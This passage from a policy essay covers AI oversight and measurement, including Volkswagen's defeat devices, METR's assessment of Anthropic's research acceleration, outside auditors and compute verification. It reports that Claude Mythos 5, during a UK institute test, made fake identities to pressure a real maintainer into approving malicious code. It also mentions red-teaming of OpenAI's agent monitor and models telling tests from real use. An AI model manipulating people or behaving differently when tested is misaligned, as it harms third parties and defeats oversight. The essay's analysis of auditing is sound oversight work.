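The agency's routine checks did not catch this. The evidence came from a small project at West Virginia University, for which the engineers had received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). According to a timeline by the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the work to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, using cars sold in the United States as examples.

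For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

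| Car | On the road, compared with the limit | In the laboratory, grams per km |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 |
| B | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

Cars A and B easily passed in the laboratory, but car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as it had in the laboratory. The road tests started with warm engines, which should have made emissions lower than in a test that includes a cold start. Car C used the same type of exhaust treatment as car B and mostly stayed within the limit, so the limit could be met in ordinary driving.

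Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The university's article *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens. Volkswagen had by then admitted to California's regulator, nearly 16 months after the engineers' report, that it had used a "defeat device". The company later pleaded guilty to three charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

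A week after it accused Volkswagen of breaking the law, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. The EU went further and began testing new models on the road in 2017. Officials had been planning the road tests since before the scandal. In October 2014, the ICCT (2014) published results from 97 road trips in 15 diesel cars, and most of the data came from members of the group preparing the European test.

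A later ICCT review suggests that Volkswagen was not an isolated case. Among European diesel cars built before the road test began, at least 77% of the tests and vehicle averages showed emissions high enough to indicate a likely defeat device. These figures show how widespread the problem was, but not whether the road test solved it.

Road tests are also less precise than laboratory tests. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, car B emitted an average of 0.26 grams per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.21. In the laboratory, the standard deviation was 0.002. The imprecision hardly matters for a car that emits six times the limit, but a few road trips would make it hard for a regulator to prove that a car was 20% over the limit. Laboratory tests are better for comparing cars, while road tests are better for checking that the results hold outside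 the laboratory.

Everyone agreed on what a gram of nitrogen oxides was, and the laboratory measured it correctly. The official unit did not help because Volkswagen could predict the test conditions. The regulator needed some measurements that the company could not prepare for, like the unannounced back-checks in Gujarat.

### Harms that nobody can check afterwards

All three problems came to light because someone could eventually observe the real quantity. Engineers could sample the same chimney a few days later or measure the exhaust on a real road, and within a year the banks' supervisors could see which borrowers had defaulted. Some AI figures, such as token counts and training compute, are similar because they leave records that an auditor with access could use to repeat part of the count. The chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe is harder to check, because a regulator may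 never see enough cases to tell a good estimate from a bad one.

If a bank with 50,000 loans predicts a default rate of 1.8%, it expects 900 defaults in a year. If the true rate is 2.5%, there will be about 1,250, and a supervisor will notice. If ten AI developers each put their yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years is about 99% if they are right and about 90% if the true risk is one in 1,000. A decade without a disaster would therefore barely help the regulator decide between the two.

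Banking supervisors have faced a milder form of this problem. The Basel Committee restricted the use of models partly because it concluded that some assets, such as loans that very rarely default, "cannot be modelled reliably or robustly". It could instead use a standard approach based on long experience of lending. An AI regulator could similarly set a minimum for reported training compute, using the formula based on parameters and training tokens, but it has no standard formula for the risk of a catastrophe.

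## Independent measurement of AI companies

Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more accurate once the plants could no longer choose, pay or dismiss them. As of December 2026, the private evaluators who examine AI companies lack that independence. They need the company's agreement, and the company decides what records they see and can usually restrict what they publish. They have still learned things that the companies had not disclosed. The fullest example is METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

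### How fast Anthropic improves its models

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR devoted roughly 2.5 full-time positions to the work, and its staff were at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models but could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try those models itself, so it relied on the company's scores.

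METR's main calculation used AECI, Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. Since October 2025 the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

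Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The company's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, and nobody outside the company could have included them without its help.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls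 also measure how fast people work, not how fast models improve, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run. But a company that could choose which speedup to report could defend either 2 or 12 times.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. The redacted evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it (quoted in Brinsa).

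Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. This is a plausible reason to keep the evidence from competitors, who would learn a lot from knowing which methods had worked, but it doesn't justify keeping it from a government. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the unredacted version and say publicly whether it supported the conclusions.

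The missing evidence matters because Anthropic's own threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, caused in large part by automation. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

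A measurement this uncertain cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was defensible, but it did not tell readers how close the estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not writing for the team, said that the models appeared to have crossed it.

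The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4 across all developers: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. A regulator enforcing this threshold would have to choose a baseline before it could say whether the company had complied.

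### The review of Anthropic's staff survey

METR had less information when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and its main evidence was the survey of 16 employees. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied the survey questions, an internal review and some results from its monitoring of the pace of research.

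METR objected that the lowest available answer, a chance below 50%, was too broad to rule out the danger. The survey's wording also had problems that the published summary did not show. Respondents could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could encourage low answers.

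METR also learned that one of the five employees Anthropic contacted again never directly answered the question. The claim that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold was therefore inaccurate, since only 15 had said they did not believe this. Anthropic was expected to correct the claim, so METR dropped the criticism from its updated review and explained the change in an appendix.

Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate research. METR's more basic objection was that progress could accelerate greatly before that point. For example, AI might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the research direction. A survey about replacing whole employees could miss this acceleration.

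The evaluators still agreed that the risk was very low, though they found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. They relied instead on their own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use does not exist before a model's release. The review began on 6 March, a month after Opus 4.6 came out, and METR (2026) published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

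METR also depended on Anthropic in other ways. It saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, and Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, though it did not do so or redact anything. For a later evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The November assessment gave METR far more evidence and sole control of its conclusions, according to Brinsa, but still no power to publish the evidence.

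### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

Evaluations like these were voluntary arrangements between one company and one non-profit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) is meant to make them more general. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: a company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

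The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

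Each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm assesses controls it helped design. Presumably, then, the company may also pay the auditor directly, set the scope of the work and replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right that the accord leaves these matters undefined.

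The companies also write the standards. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the minimum standards due in January are internal. An auditor could therefore find that a company fully complied with a weak standard. Stan lists no date for publishing an auditor's findings. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, the measures might eventually become law, but for now a company that misses a deadline breaks no rule.

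Two of the six had already made arrangements with evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord and names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The accord lets the companies decide how much access to give, so both arrangements may satisfy it.

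Apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, METR takes no payment from the company, which removes one source of pressure. Anthropic's criteria for independence also rule out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially. But an unpaid evaluator can still depend on a company for access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A rule that guaranteed access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator published, would address this dependence better than a ban on payment.

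Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If all six companies had four assessments of that size each year, the work would occupy about 14 people full-time. Those people are hard to find because the companies want to employ them too. One member of METR's team turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand models, that professional auditors know how to assess controls and evidence, and that most assessments need both skills. She also worries that expensive audits would exclude smaller developers, which is a good reason to match the depth of an audit to the danger of the model.

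### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Government testers do not depend on fees from the companies whose models they test. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. Both test closed models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In late 2024, under their earlier names, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A developer cannot dismiss either body, but it can decline to share its next model.

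The British institute focuses on dangerous abilities and on how easily people can defeat a model's safeguards, and it publishes much of its testing software so that others can repeat its work. CAISI does similar work but also compares foreign models with American ones. In September 2025, it published results for three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private, and found that the models trailed leading American ones. It did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone could download the models. Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, and other countries may want a second opinion on such comparisons because CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American industry.

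Official testing has its own risks. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the British institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. California's incident law makes developers responsible for reporting, so a legislature that relies more on outside testers should also decide who reports what happens in their tests.

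### Checking compute, abilities and logs

An auditor cannot confirm how much computation went into a model by running a short test on the finished model. The auditor needs records of the chips, and the task differs depending on whether the developer has declared the training run.

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold of 10^25, and its cloud company's records show 7 million hours on H100 chips. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the declaration is true if they averaged 36% of full speed. That is plausible, but the auditor would need the developer's logs to confirm it. The cloud records alone could prove that the run was below the threshold only if they showed fewer than about 2.8 million hours, because even at full speed the chips could not have reached 10^25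 operations in that time.

An undeclared run is harder to find, because the developer might have used a second cloud company or its own data centre. An inspector would need a register of where the chips are and some way to learn what each one has been doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who later joined OpenAI, proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare a sample of these snapshots with the developer's declared runs. If an undeclared run used a share f of the registered chips, and inspectors checked k chips at random, their chance of finding at least one involved would be about

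1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of a developer's chips were involved in a violation, checking 60 chips at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, however many chips there were in total. Inspection could therefore be cheap if every chip kept a reliable record. The calculation fails if the developer has unregistered chips.

Even a company that agrees to an outside assessment may not let outsiders verify how it uses its compute. Anthropic had published how it divides its computing power as one of its three measures of the pace of development, and METR planned to check the split between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the decision. Outsiders therefore still have to take the company's word for one of the few figures they might have verified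 from machine records.

Outsiders can verify a model's abilities with secret test questions, without access to its training. METR used its own research tasks on Mythos 5.1, and Epoch AI withholds some mathematics problems from OpenAI. But when outsiders test a closed model through the company's servers, the company could keep the questions. The testers must therefore trust a promise not to do so, replace the questions regularly, or run the model on machines the company does not control. Developers worry most about the last option because someone could steal the model.

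Direct access to internal logs is the best way to investigate incidents and monitoring. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the 21 July version of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR had not verified the fixes. An audit contract should give evaluators the right to return and check fixes, because finding a fault does not give them that right.

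| Evidence | What it can verify | Main gap | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Chip-hours in declared runs | Other providers, and how fast the chips ran | Companies keep them for billing |
| Records inside chips | Declared runs and signs of undeclared ones | Unregistered chips | Research proposals and prototypes |
| Secret tests | Abilities of the model tested | Poor testing or leaked questions | In use |
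| Internal logs and interviews | Incidents, monitoring and research pace | Missing logs and redactions | In use at a few companies |
| Trusted execution | Which program ran, including a token counter | Scale and privacy | Prototypes |

Developers can fairly object that each outsider with deep access adds another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

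Anthropic reduces the risk of leaked secrets by keeping the evidence on its own premises. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company provides six METR employees with equipment and workspace. This means the company could in principle see what the evaluators were looking at. An auditor searching for deliberate concealment would need separate equipment, or at least a way to make copies of the evidence that the company could not later alter.

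### How much assurance an audit gives

A company can truthfully say that outsiders have audited it whether they spent a week reading a report or a year inspecting its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his co-authors, proposes that every audit state how much assurance it offers. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

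METR's work at Anthropic was unusually deep but still closer to the bottom of this scale than the top. It lasted eleven weeks and relied on records that the company selected and could withhold. After an earlier pilot review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The findings still have some value, because Anthropic shared a private estimate that was less favourable than its public one, which a company intent on deception would be very unlikely to do. But they depend on the company's good faith, and stating the review's level on the scale would make this clear to readers who see only the word "independent".

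Levels could also fill part of the gap in the White House accord. The companies could still choose their auditors but promise a minimum level, which would let officials compare six audits that might otherwise have little in common. But the level could become a target. If a law required level 2, companies would look for the cheapest audit that qualified, and auditors would compete to provide it. Someone other than the companies and their auditors would have to check the ratings, as the back-checkers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

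### When the instruments stop working

A thorough audit can still use a test that no longer works. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that regulators should monitor their own measurement tools as closely as they monitor AI. Replacing an outdated benchmark with a harder one is necessary, but it doesn't correct the assumptions that made the first one seem adequate. The essay calls for regular reviews of whether each measure still tracks the ability or danger it was meant to track.

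It lists several warning signs: scores suddenly reach the top of the scale, the leading systems become hard to tell apart, scores rise without any matching change in the real world, or test questions turn up in training data. Some of these signs have already appeared. Anthropic's automated tests of research ability became too easy, so the company turned to a staff survey with serious faults. The benchmarks behind its capability index are also becoming saturated, as METR noted in November, so the ratio of 1.9 may be harder to update next year.

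The essay also proposes using several measures that constrain one another, without combining them into a single score, and giving the work to several evaluators with different incentives. Each benchmark would expire unless someone showed that it still worked. The essay's model for planned revision is the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices that use AI, under which a plan states in advance what will change in a device and how to validate each change.

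Not every measure decays over time. A chip-hour recorded next year will mean the same as one recorded now. The connection between chip-hours and danger can weaken, however, so reviewers should examine that connection rather than the count. Tests of ability need much more frequent review, because developers can train on similar tasks and models may be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use.

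Sunset clauses could also help the companies they are meant to constrain. Suppose a law requires stronger security when a model passes a certain test, and the test expires because every new model passes it. If nobody has agreed on a replacement, the duty disappears just as models become more capable. A legislature could avoid this by applying the stronger duty to every new model from a covered developer until the regulator approves another test. The developer would then have a reason to help build one quickly, and the regulator would need enough expertise to reject a test that let models escape the duty by failing too easily.
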